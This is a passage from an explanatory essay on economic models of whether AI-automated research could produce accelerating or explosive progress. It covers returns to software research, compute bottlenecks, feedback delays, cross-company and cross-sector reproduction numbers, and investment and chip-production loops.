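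If every improvement were like this, doubling training efficiency would increase the number of AI researchers only 1.41-fold, an elasticity of 0.5. The loop through AI would then have a strength of 0.3 instead of 0.6. With β at 0.5, the total would be 0.8, and growth would fade instead of accelerating. Other improvements reduce only the compute needed to run a model, and Eth and Davidson expect training and runtime efficiency to grow at roughly similar rates. Still, with these values of λ and β, growth accelerates only if the elasticity is above 0.83.

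Cunningham and colleagues place AI capability between algorithmic efficiency and research, which makes it possible to identify the capabilities that matter for the feedback loop. The loop requires only the skills that improve algorithms, such as writing and testing code. It could therefore speed up while skills that matter to the rest of the economy improve slowly, perhaps because AI lacks good training data for them. For this reason, a forecast of explosive growth in algorithmic efficiency does not necessarily imply explosive economic growth.

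Loops through revenue and chips add to the total. The elasticities can also change as AI improves, so a total above one today does not guarantee acceleration next year.

### How much of the research AI has to do

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the full automation of AI research from the point at which progress takes off. Many people have treated the two as the same since 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues call research *automatable* when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers for the same cost, though companies might still employ people after that because of regulation or slow adoption. Automation does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress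 keeps speeding up with human labour and computing held fixed. In the example with β at 0.75, progress fades even though AI does all the research.

Full automation may not be necessary either. Suppose people and AI do the research together, and total labour is H^(1−s) × (CA)^s, where H is a fixed number of people and s is the elasticity of total labour with respect to AI labour. The loop through AI then has strength sλ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the total exceeds one when s is above 0.83, so it can pass one while people still contribute.

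That result assumes, generously, that enough extra AI labour can make up for any shortage of people. The opposite assumption is that some tasks are essential and only people can do them. Eth and Davidson imagine AI taking over 95 percent of research tasks, so that human researchers put all their time into the remaining 5 percent, which then get 20 times as much effort. If there is always enough AI labour for the other tasks, research as a whole also gets 20 times the effort, and with λ at 0.6, progress becomes about six times as fast.

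But this speed-up happens only once. The number of people is fixed, so the growth exponent returns to 1 − β. If β is 0.5, the growth rate falls back to its old level once efficiency has risen 36-fold. If efficiency had been doubling every year, the 36-fold rise takes 2.4 years instead of 5.2. A forecast that omitted the speed-up would be far too low, but the speed-up does not sustain itself. Even a measured six-fold increase in research speed would therefore not show that AI had crossed the threshold.

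### Eth and Davidson's estimate

Eth and Davidson try to measure the returns to software research, which they call r. (Ord uses r for the growth exponent p, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.) They imagine an AI that writes one research paper a month on fixed hardware. After two papers, its efficiency has doubled and the hardware can run two AIs. If the next two doublings take six and 18 papers, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months and so on, and the modelled efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

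They count research effort cumulatively, so 200 people working for a year put in twice as much effort as 100 people. They count improvements in ability as well as efficiency as software progress, so software has doubled if a smarter model adds as much to research as twice as many copies of the old one would.

Eth and Davidson's basic calculation leaves out duplicated effort, which amounts to setting λ at 1 and β at 1/r. This leaves the threshold at r = 1 but exaggerates how quickly progress accelerates above it or slows below it. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last, compared with 7 percent in the example with λ at 0.6. They acknowledge this, and expect AI researchers to duplicate less work than human researchers because AIs are easier to coordinate.

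We can estimate r from human research, before AI does the research itself. On a path of steady growth, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. To measure software growth, Eth and Davidson collect studies of how much less computing a task needs over time. OpenAI found that training an image-recognition system to a fixed standard took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Epoch AI estimated a doubling time of 9 months for similar systems and about 8 months for language models, with a range of 5 to 14 months for the latter. Allowing for faster progress in reducing the computing needed to run models, Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of about 6 months for AI software today.

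To measure research effort, they use the number of human researchers in each field. The resulting values of r are

- 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4
- 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error
- 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems
- 1.1 for linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under constraints
- 0.8 for computer chess.

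Four of the five are above 1, but the range for image recognition alone runs from 0.8, at which each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last, to 2.4, at which each takes a third less time.

Their best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more computing power every year, while hardware stays fixed in their scenario. They estimate a 30 to 60 percent chance of a software intelligence explosion (accelerating progress from software alone) if social factors do not slow AI down. Forethought's shorter note cites a related estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the chance at about 50 percent.

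These probabilities fit the evidence. A range of 0.5 to 2 runs from half the threshold to twice the threshold, so it provides almost no evidence about which side is more likely. It does rule out some extreme forecasts, since each doubling would take between 29 percent less time than the last (at 2) and twice as long (at 0.5).

The starting speed matters as well. Eth and Davidson give an example in which software doubles in the first month after AI takes over the research. With r at 0.7, progress slows, but software still improves about 30-fold within a year, which they consider roughly comparable to the yearly improvement of today's leading AI systems, including gains from new hardware. With r at 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the software level in the model reaches infinity in under three months.

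### Is headcount a good measure of research effort?

The estimate divides one growth rate by another, so an error in measured research effort causes an error in r. Ho and Whitfill argue that the usual measures are poor. Modern AI research consists largely of experiments on expensive computers, which counts of people or papers leave out. These counts also miss ideas from other fields. For example, residual connections, a design feature used in language models, owe much to work on computer vision.

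Their figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 show how much the choice matters. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, spending on computing about 3.7-fold, and the training efficiency of language models about 3-fold. In continuous rates, these are 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1. With staff as the only input,

r = 1.1 / 0.85 = 1.3

Ho and Whitfill instead estimate that about two thirds of research spending goes on computing and weight the inputs accordingly:

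r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

Adding computing as an input moves the estimate from above the threshold to just below it. Cunningham and colleagues also weight each input by its share of spending. They reason that a company trying to get the most research for its money will spend most on the inputs that contribute most. If companies misjudge how much each input contributes, the weights are wrong but still reflect what the companies believe.

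Including research outside the company would have the opposite effect on the estimate. Ho and Whitfill think staff and computing have probably grown more slowly at universities than at AI companies, so including universities would lower the growth of research effort and raise r. Nobody knows by how much, partly because there are no good figures for academic computing over time.

Eth and Davidson accept that researcher counts may miss some of the true research effort. They address the point about other fields most directly when discussing chips, where the same problem arises. Uncounted research biases r only if it grew at a different rate from counted research. If true effort was always three times the headcount, both grew at the same rate and r is unchanged. This is a good answer to the complaint that headcount is too low, but not to the omission of computing, which grew much faster than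 staff.

They say that growing computing power, more than people, may have driven past progress, and they cut r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 to allow for this. Halving r is more than enough to correct the OpenAI figures, which fall by only a quarter when computing is included. But the cut also has to cover a separate problem, because AI researchers on fixed hardware would run short of computing power for experiments. In the simplest formula that Ho and Whitfill consider, that shortage alone reduces r to a third of its value, which puts all their estimates below 1.

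Software growth is at least as uncertain as the growth of effort. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) finds that some earlier analyses of a software explosion relied on estimates that were too conservative. Cunningham and colleagues cite it for growth of 10-fold a year across all stages of AI development, compared with an older estimate of 3-fold for the main training stage. With 10-fold growth, the OpenAI calculation gives an r of 2.0 instead of 0.96. Epoch's article also suggests that much of this progress may come from better data, not new algorithms. If so, spending on data should count as an input, and r would come back down if that spending grew quickly.

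The calculation also assumes that software has improved at a steady rate. If progress was speeding up, as it may have when developers began training models to reason, dividing one growth rate by the other underestimates r.

Staff, computing and efficiency have risen together, so more years of the same data would do little to separate their effects. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments. A laboratory could give randomly chosen researchers larger or smaller computing budgets and compare how many improvements they find. Researchers could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The largest of those tests would need as much computing as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford.

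## Delays, bottlenecks and ceilings in the research loop

AI experiments take time and computing power, but in the equation dA/dt = kA^p, every improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. The equation also lets extra researchers make up for a shortage of computing power, and its exponent stays the same however far efficiency has risen. A forecast based on this equation includes the research loop but omits most of what restrains it, so the forecast can still be far too high.

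### Delays

A better training method helps research only after a company has trained a model with it, tested the model and set it to work. Ord calls the time that one trip around a feedback loop takes the *generation time*, a term from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the times that successive trips take. Ord proves that such a model has a singularity exactly when

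- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time, and
- the improvements from all the trips add up to infinity.

Efficiency can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many trips around the research loop fit in before then, because a finite number of finite improvements, however large, cannot add up to infinity. If infinitely many trips do fit, the size of each improvement hardly matters, and one unit per trip is enough.

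An example Solomonoff published in 1985 meets both conditions. AI researchers take over the work of doubling computer speed, and each doubling makes them twice as fast. The first doubling takes 2 years, the next 1 year, the next half a year and so on, so speed becomes infinite after 4 years. Moravec later found that speed would still become infinite in a finite time if it grew more slowly, with the tenth generation of machines 100 times as fast as the first and the hundredth 10,000 times as fast.

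Generation times can also shrink towards zero too slowly to produce a singularity. Suppose successive trips around the loop take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on. The loop completes about 12,000 trips in ten years, but the total time still grows without limit as trips are added.

Now take a loop that always takes six months, and give it the explosive equation from earlier, with p at 1.5 and k at 0.693. Each model does research for half a year at the pace its own efficiency allows, and all its discoveries go into the next model:

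next A = A + 0.5 × 0.693 × A^1.5

| Years | A, if discoveries take effect at once | A, if they take effect every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.34 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 4.40 |
| 2.5 | 56 | 7.60 |
| 3 | past the singularity | 14.9 |
| 4 | – | 106 |
| 5 | – | 4,100 |
| 6 | – | 10 million |

A still grows explosively in the delayed model, rising 7-fold in the fourth year and 39-fold in the fifth. But it remains finite on every date. After 2.9 years, when A becomes infinite in the model without a delay, it has risen less than 8-fold in the delayed model.

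By the sixth year, efficiency in the delayed model doubles about once a month, although each trip around the research loop still takes six months. Shrinking doubling times, like those METR has measured for time horizons, are therefore not a sign of an approaching singularity. To detect one, a forecaster would need to know how quickly generation times are falling, and Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report these times.

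He thinks it highly unlikely that companies can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, and designing a better method for the main stage of training takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But a better scaffold is a small part of a better AI system, so this fast loop should soon run out of improvements if the model stays the same.

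Suppose each trip around the research loop raises efficiency by 50 percent, the first trip takes a year, and each later trip takes 20 percent less time than the one before. Infinitely many trips then fit into five years, so the model has a singularity. If no trip can take less than a month, the loop reaches that floor after 12 trips and 4.7 years, when efficiency has risen 130-fold. Every later trip takes a month, so growth is exponential again, at 130-fold a year. Ord finds a sequence like this plausible, followed by a plateau when improvements run out.

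A forecast without a singularity can still be alarming. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

### Shortages of computing for experiments

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a shortage of computing for experiments as one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. How much the shortage matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If computing becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use σ percent more computing per employee.

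For example, suppose that research effort depends equally on labour L and experimental computing E:

effort = [½E^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Both inputs start at 1, computing stays there, and AI multiplies the labour.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
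| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the fixed supply of computing puts a ceiling on effort, though that ceiling may be well above the starting point. If the company starts with a tenth as much labour and σ is 0.5, effort can rise 11-fold before it reaches the same ceiling. The speed-up then happens only once, as it does when people must do the last few research tasks.

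Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how the threshold for accelerating progress depends on σ when AI can do all the research. If σ is above 1, λ must still exceed β. If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by the weight of labour in research must exceed β. With λ at 0.6 and a weight of one third, the product is 0.2, so progress would not accelerate if β were 0.5. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion as well.

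To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff, wages, computing and its price for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each of one company in one year. They then measured how computing per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages, and estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that labour can easily replace computing.

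They also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models. The input is then the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research computing divided by the computing it uses to train its leading models. In this version, the estimated σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

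An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose that computing becomes half as expensive relative to wages, and that a company with a constant staff uses four times as much of it for research. Computing per employee has doubled twice while its relative price has halved once, so σ is 2. Suppose also that the leading model now takes four times as much computing to train. The company can then run the same number of large experiments as before, but each costs twice as much relative to wages. The number of experiments per employee hasn't changed even though their relative price has doubled, so σ is 0.

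The data are too weak to choose between the versions. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for research computing, from OpenAI in 2024, when it was a third of training computing. They applied that ratio to every company and year, so the number of large experiments cannot change in their data. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which 90 percent of research and development computing was used for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs.

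The estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculate computing prices differently. These data therefore don't establish whether labour can replace computing, and a forecaster who assumes either answer is making a judgement. That judgement depends largely on whether AI researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

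### Algorithms that need more computing

Small experiments would have been a poor guide to some of the most important past discoveries. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes tests on language models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading models of 2023. The researchers changed one component at a time and measured how much more computing a model needed to reach the same standard. Most improvements reduced the computing needed by less than half. Together, they made a model 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would predict 21.7 times.

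The main exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older design for language models, to the Transformer, on which today's models are based. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a modern Transformer to reach a low standard of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the computing that notable models used in 2023 gives even an early Transformer an advantage of about 350-fold over the LSTM. Extrapolating this far is risky, and better settings for the LSTM might reduce the gap, but the gap also widens within the tested range.

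This also complicates the measurement of algorithmic progress. In a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same design, efficiency rises by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, simply because the models are growing, but doesn't rise at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. An estimate of the returns to software research that uses an old design as its baseline can therefore count gains from buying more computers as gains from research.

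With fixed computing, such gains could run out. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T

in which C is AI capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computing. If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to a million then does nothing, because the developer lacks the computing to use the better algorithms. The research loop would keep producing discoveries without producing better AI.

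They also offer the reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because their companies kept buying larger computers. If computing stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This is a sensible economic argument, but nobody has tested how fast such progress could be. For now, the evidence is a reason to expect software progress on fixed computing to be slower than the historical rate, by an unknown amount.

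Small experiments can also mislead researchers about which algorithms to pursue. An influential 2020 rule for dividing computing between model size and training data was wrong, partly because the tests behind it used models that were too small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that correcting the rule made training 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 levels of computing. An AI researcher confined to small experiments could make similar mistakes, or discard an idea that works only at a larger scale.

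### Growth spurts and narrow gains

Even with ample computing, AI is likely to improve some parts of its own development much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts whose costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the parts, overall efficiency A satisfies

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose a process has two parts that each use 50 units of computing, and AI halves the amount one of them needs every year. The total falls from 100 units to 75, then to 62.5, 56.25 and 53.1. Overall efficiency rises by 33 percent in the first year, but by only 20, 11 and 6 percent in the next three. It can never more than double unless AI also improves the other part.

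Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a *growth spurt*. A spurt can also end because an algorithm approaches a natural ceiling. For example, if the low-level programs that run on a chip reach half of its theoretical speed, perfecting them can at most double their speed. Spurts seem most likely where a computer can check a result quickly, as when AI makes existing models faster to run. New model designs take much longer to check.

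Some evidence suggests that AI agents run out of improvements early. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, whereas human researchers kept finding improvements at greater expense. This was one task, and more capable agents may get further. Still, a forecaster who measured only the progress from the first few hundred dollars would have overestimated what the agents could achieve.

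The research loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call *narrow* capabilities. *Broad* capabilities, which raise economic output, also accelerate, but only if better algorithms keep improving them enough.

Suppose the growth exponent is 1.1, so the growth rate of efficiency rises by 7 percent with every doubling of efficiency. Suppose also that the elasticity of broad capabilities with respect to efficiency falls by 13 percent with every doubling, perhaps because good training data are scarce. Broad capabilities then grow about 7 percent more slowly after each doubling, even though research is speeding up. The fall in the elasticity subtracts 0.2 from the growth exponent, leaving 0.9.

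The split between research and other skills may not last, because a system that is good only at research might discover how to make AI learn from far fewer examples, which would help with work that has little training data. But treating capability as a single number in a forecast requires assuming that narrow and broad skills improve together.

A measure of AI capability can go to infinity without AI's abilities becoming unlimited. Ord compares the time horizon to the average time a machine runs between failures, which goes to infinity when reliability reaches 100 percent. A time horizon could in principle do the same. AI would then be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's tests, but it might still be poor at learning on the job or at original work.

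### When the slower kind of progress sets the pace

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of work on any of them holds back the rest. The paper shows that acceleration can sustain itself only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough, and that the slower one sets the long-run pace.

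Its formula for total research shows why. Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and enough computing to do the work of another 100, AI can do half of the tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Total research then equals the work of 200 people.

| Change | Research, in researcher equivalents |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| AI becomes 100 times as efficient | 396 |
| AI can do 90 percent of the tasks | 200 |
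| Both | 5,500 |

Efficiency alone can at most double research, because people still have to do half the tasks. Greater capability alone adds nothing in this example, because it spreads the same amount of computing over more tasks. Together, they increase research about 28-fold.

The paper then estimates returns for efficiency and capability, defined in the same way as the returns to software research. Both must exceed 1 for an explosion. The estimate is 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. In simulations that draw the uncertain inputs at random, both exceed 1 in 49 percent of runs, and efficiency is the slower of the two in 80 percent. The paper warns that the 49 percent is not a probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

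The paper estimates capability from the growth of METR's time horizon and the lengths of 96 of METR's test tasks. It calculates that AI takes over about 60 percent of the remaining human work each time the horizon doubles. That is a bold extrapolation, because some research projects last months and the test tasks may not resemble research. But even if the estimate of capability returns were much too high, the same kind of progress would still be slower.

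For the same reason, faster growth in time horizons would make little difference. The calculation uses a doubling time of 131 days. With the 110 days in METR's November report, the returns for capability would rise from 3.45 to about 4.1, but the returns for efficiency would stay at 1.07 and remain the limiting factor. A forecaster who tracks only time horizons may therefore be following the wrong quantity. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether both returns exceed 1.

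The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so a shortage of it would be a further obstacle that the model doesn't count. It also leaves out full automation, and it treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as merely more efficient at that task. The last two simplifications could make the estimates too low.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists describe the growth of an epidemic by its reproduction number, the average number of people that each infected person infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the idea to AI research. The *recursive reproduction number* is

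R = (gain in research productivity × share of the gain that gets through) / increase in difficulty

The gain and the increase in difficulty both result from a small improvement in AI. The share that gets through accounts for losses before the next model, such as when reviewers cannot keep up with AI-written code or a promising result fails in a full training run. Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle if R is above 1, and its effects fade if R is below 1.

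In the Jones equation with AI doing all the research, the gain is λ and the increase in difficulty is β. If the full gain passes through, R equals λ/β, the returns to software research. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, R is 1.2, but if only 80 percent of the gain passes through, R falls to 0.96 and the acceleration disappears. Estimates of λ and β alone would not show this.

Burtsev also shows why the speed of progress is a poor guide to R. In the basic model, spending more on research speeds up progress without changing R, so progress can be fast when R is below 1 and slow when R is above 1. The delay also limits amplification, because a company cannot amplify an improvement by more than a factor of R per cycle, however much effort it adds. If R is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the limit is 1.44-fold a year.

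A period of amplification can end by itself as researchers use up what a given approach to AI has to offer. Further progress then gets harder and R falls below 1, until a new approach makes progress easier again. As with solar power, a loop can still matter when R is below 1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, which use invented parameters, R never exceeds 1, but the loop shortens the time to reach a given level of AI from 96 years to 74.

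The loops described so far run either inside one company or across a field modeled as a single unit. But companies also learn from each other's papers, software and products, and from the staff they hire. Suppose there are three similar companies, each with an R of 0.7 on its own. An improvement worth 1 unit leads to 0.7 units in the next cycle, then 0.49, and eventually dies out. Now suppose every improvement also leads to 0.2 units at each of the other two companies. One unit then produces 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1 units across the field in the next cycle, and 1.21 units in the cycle after that. Progress across the field amplifies itself, although it would die out in any one company alone.

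When companies differ, Burtsev puts these numbers in a table with a row for each company receiving improvements and a column for each company producing them. The field's reproduction number is the table's largest eigenvalue, which is the factor by which improvements eventually grow per cycle once they have spread between the companies.

In Burtsev's scenarios, an open field with 20 percent less research effort takes 2.8 years to go from the lower to the higher of two advanced levels of AI, while a field of secretive companies takes 6.1 years. Nobody has measured how much improvements at one company help another, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism. Openness would help less if the companies often made the same discoveries independently. But a forecaster who finds the loop too weak to sustain itself inside one company cannot conclude that it is too weak across the whole field.

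## Chips and investment that respond to AI capability

Most models of the research loop fix the supply of computing in advance, but companies buy more computing when their AI improves, because better AI earns more revenue and attracts more investors. This investment loop can keep AI progress going when progress from software research alone would fade. It can also run in reverse, since it depends on what investors expect, how fast factories can make chips and how much of its income an economy can spend on AI.

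### From better AI to more computing

Better AI first has to bring in money, either because customers pay for it or because investors expect them to. The company spends the money on computing and training data, which improve its next model. Some of the computing is used for research, to run experiments and AI systems that do research. The rest is used to train larger models, which raises capability even if nobody finds a better algorithm.

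Cunningham and colleagues show how to add these effects to the research loop. Take a company with the figures from the earlier example, 0.4 for past discoveries and 0.3 for the loop through AI, with which progress fades while computing stays fixed. Now suppose that

- 1 percent more algorithmic efficiency, or 1 percent more training computing, raises capability by 0.6 percent
- 1 percent more capability raises the company's budget by 0.5 percent
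- 1 percent more research computing speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.5 percent.

To combine the loops, Cunningham and colleagues divide each one that passes through algorithmic research by 1 minus the elasticity for past discoveries, which is 0.6 here. Progress accelerates if the results add up to more than 1:

- AI that helps with research: 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5
- money for training: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3
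- money for research computing: (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.6 = 0.25

The total of 1.05 is just enough for progress to accelerate when all the loops run together. Progress would fade with software research alone or with bigger training runs alone.

Nobody has measured these elasticities well. Cunningham and colleagues would like to know, for example, how the cost of raising money changes as a company's models improve. They leave the money loops out of their calibration, partly because these loops are slower than the research loop. Microsoft's lease commitments illustrate the delay. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the leases Microsoft had signed but not yet begun grew from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026, with starting dates as late as fiscal year 2031.

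In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Growth in combined revenue can accelerate even when each company grows at a steady rate, so these figures do not necessarily show a feedback loop gaining strength. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. If one company starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3-fold a year, and another starts with 10 and grows 10-fold a year, their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third.

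Cunningham and colleagues say that AI companies' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations rather than on current revenue.

Larger companies that rent computing power to AI developers or develop AI themselves do much of the construction. Wachter and Wachter added up capital spending at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
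|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, $ billion | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| As a share of US output | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

The totals include warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, but these can't explain the rise. For comparison, investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5 percent of US output in the late 1990s. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion of spending by the same companies, excluding Oracle, in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

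In January, these four companies planned to spend about $640 billion in 2026. By October the figure was $720–740 billion, so a forecast that treated the January plans as fixed would have been about 12 percent too low. We would expect such an increase if investment responds to AI, but it doesn't prove that better AI was the cause. The companies may also have paid more for each chip.

### Better chips and more chip factories

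The investment loop works with today's chip designs and human builders. AI could also improve the supply of computing directly, by designing better chips or running the factories that make them. Forethought treats these as two further feedback loops and estimates the returns for each with the same method it uses for software research.

Forethought starts from an estimate that chip performance has recently doubled about five times for each doubling of all research inputs. If thinking accounts for 60 percent of those inputs, doubling only the thinking gives about three doublings. Better chips let developers train smarter models as well as run more copies, which might raise the figure to six. Forethought then lowers it to about four because the easy improvements come first, and again because experts believe current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. The result is still well above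 the threshold of 1, but some of these adjustments are rough guesses that change the estimate a lot.

Chip production also needs physical work, so this loop requires robots that can build chip factories and more robots. Doubling the number of robots could then double how much they build, which puts the returns at 1, and better robots would raise the returns above that. Scarce raw materials would lower the returns, but in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

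| Feedback loops | Forethought's probability of accelerating progress |
|---|---|
| Software alone | about 50% |
| Chip technology alone | about 65% |
| Chip production alone | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
| All three | about 90% |

Forethought's combined probabilities are lower than they would be if the loops were independent, because the same facts could weaken several loops. For example, if extra computing adds little intelligence, both hardware loops would be weaker. If the loops were independent, there would be an 83 percent chance that either the software loop or the chip technology loop could sustain acceleration alone, and a 97 percent chance that at least one of the three loops could.

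Production has the highest probability, but it would probably start last, since no robots can yet build a chip factory unaided. The 80 percent is therefore not the chance of an acceleration soon.

### Sectors that accelerate only together

Forethought combines the loops by adding up their returns. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) give a more general method in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They divide research into sectors, such as software and everything else, each with its own version of the Jones equation. Progress and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive. The model also includes the investment loop, because higher economic output pays for more research in every sector.

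The strengths of these effects form a matrix like Burtsev's table of companies, but with a row and a column for each sector. Cunningham and colleagues explain that each entry is the elasticity of the speed of progress in the row's sector with respect to the level reached in the column's sector. Growth becomes explosive when the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1. With only one sector, this eigenvalue is the growth exponent p.

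Consider an invented example with software and chips.

| | 1% better software | 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software progress | +0.8% | +0.3% |
| Speed of chip progress | +0.3% | +0.8% |

If only software improves, the growth exponent is 0.8, and each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the one before. Starting from a pace of one doubling a year, ten doublings take 22 years. The same is true if only chips improve. If both improve at the same rate, each 1 percent gain speeds up progress in both sectors by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 percent. The dominant eigenvalue is 1.1, so each doubling takes 7 percent less time than the last, and ten doublings take 7.2 years.

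Two sectors that cannot accelerate alone can accelerate together if and only if the product of their cross-effects exceeds the product of the amounts by which they fall short of 1. Here the pair can accelerate, because 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 is more than 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If better chips helped software research but better software did nothing for chip research, the first product would be zero and growth would fade, however strongly chips helped.

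Forethought's addition rule turns out to be a special case. Suppose the same AI workforce does both kinds of research, and its size is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. Let λ again describe duplicated effort, and let β₁ and β₂ describe how quickly ideas get harder to find in the two sectors. Each sector's own elasticity is then 1 + λ − β, and both cross-effects are λ. The test becomes

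λ² > (β₁ − λ)(β₂ − λ)

which simplifies to

λ/β₁ + λ/β₂ > 1

These two fractions are the returns to research in each sector. In the example above, λ = 0.3 and β = 0.5 in both sectors, so each sector has returns of 0.6 and the returns sum to 1.2.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also run a simple simulation with values chosen to match trends in AI progress. In it, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. Even 5 percent can matter because a weak link between sectors is enough when one of them is already close to the threshold. If software's own elasticity were 0.98 and that of chips 0.8, the product of the cross-effects would only need to exceed 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, so cross-effects of 0.1 and 0.05 would be enough.

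The simulation starts from assumed levels of automation, so the six years are not a prediction of when the singularity would come. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that with bottlenecks, the result holds only if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The result also requires the time for each trip around the feedback loop to become arbitrarily short, as any singularity does, and this is hard to believe for chip factories.

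### A planner who foresees what AI will be worth

All these models take the elasticity of investment with respect to AI capability as an input. Epoch AI's GATE model (*GATE*, 2025) instead derives investment from the choices of a single planner who runs the world economy. The planner divides output between consumption, chips, research on chips and software, and ordinary capital such as buildings. It picks the plan with the highest present value of people's current and future welfare, which depends on how much they consume.

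More computing power lets AI take over more tasks and lets more digital workers do the tasks AI can already do. Building quickly costs extra, so the planner can't acquire all the chips at once.

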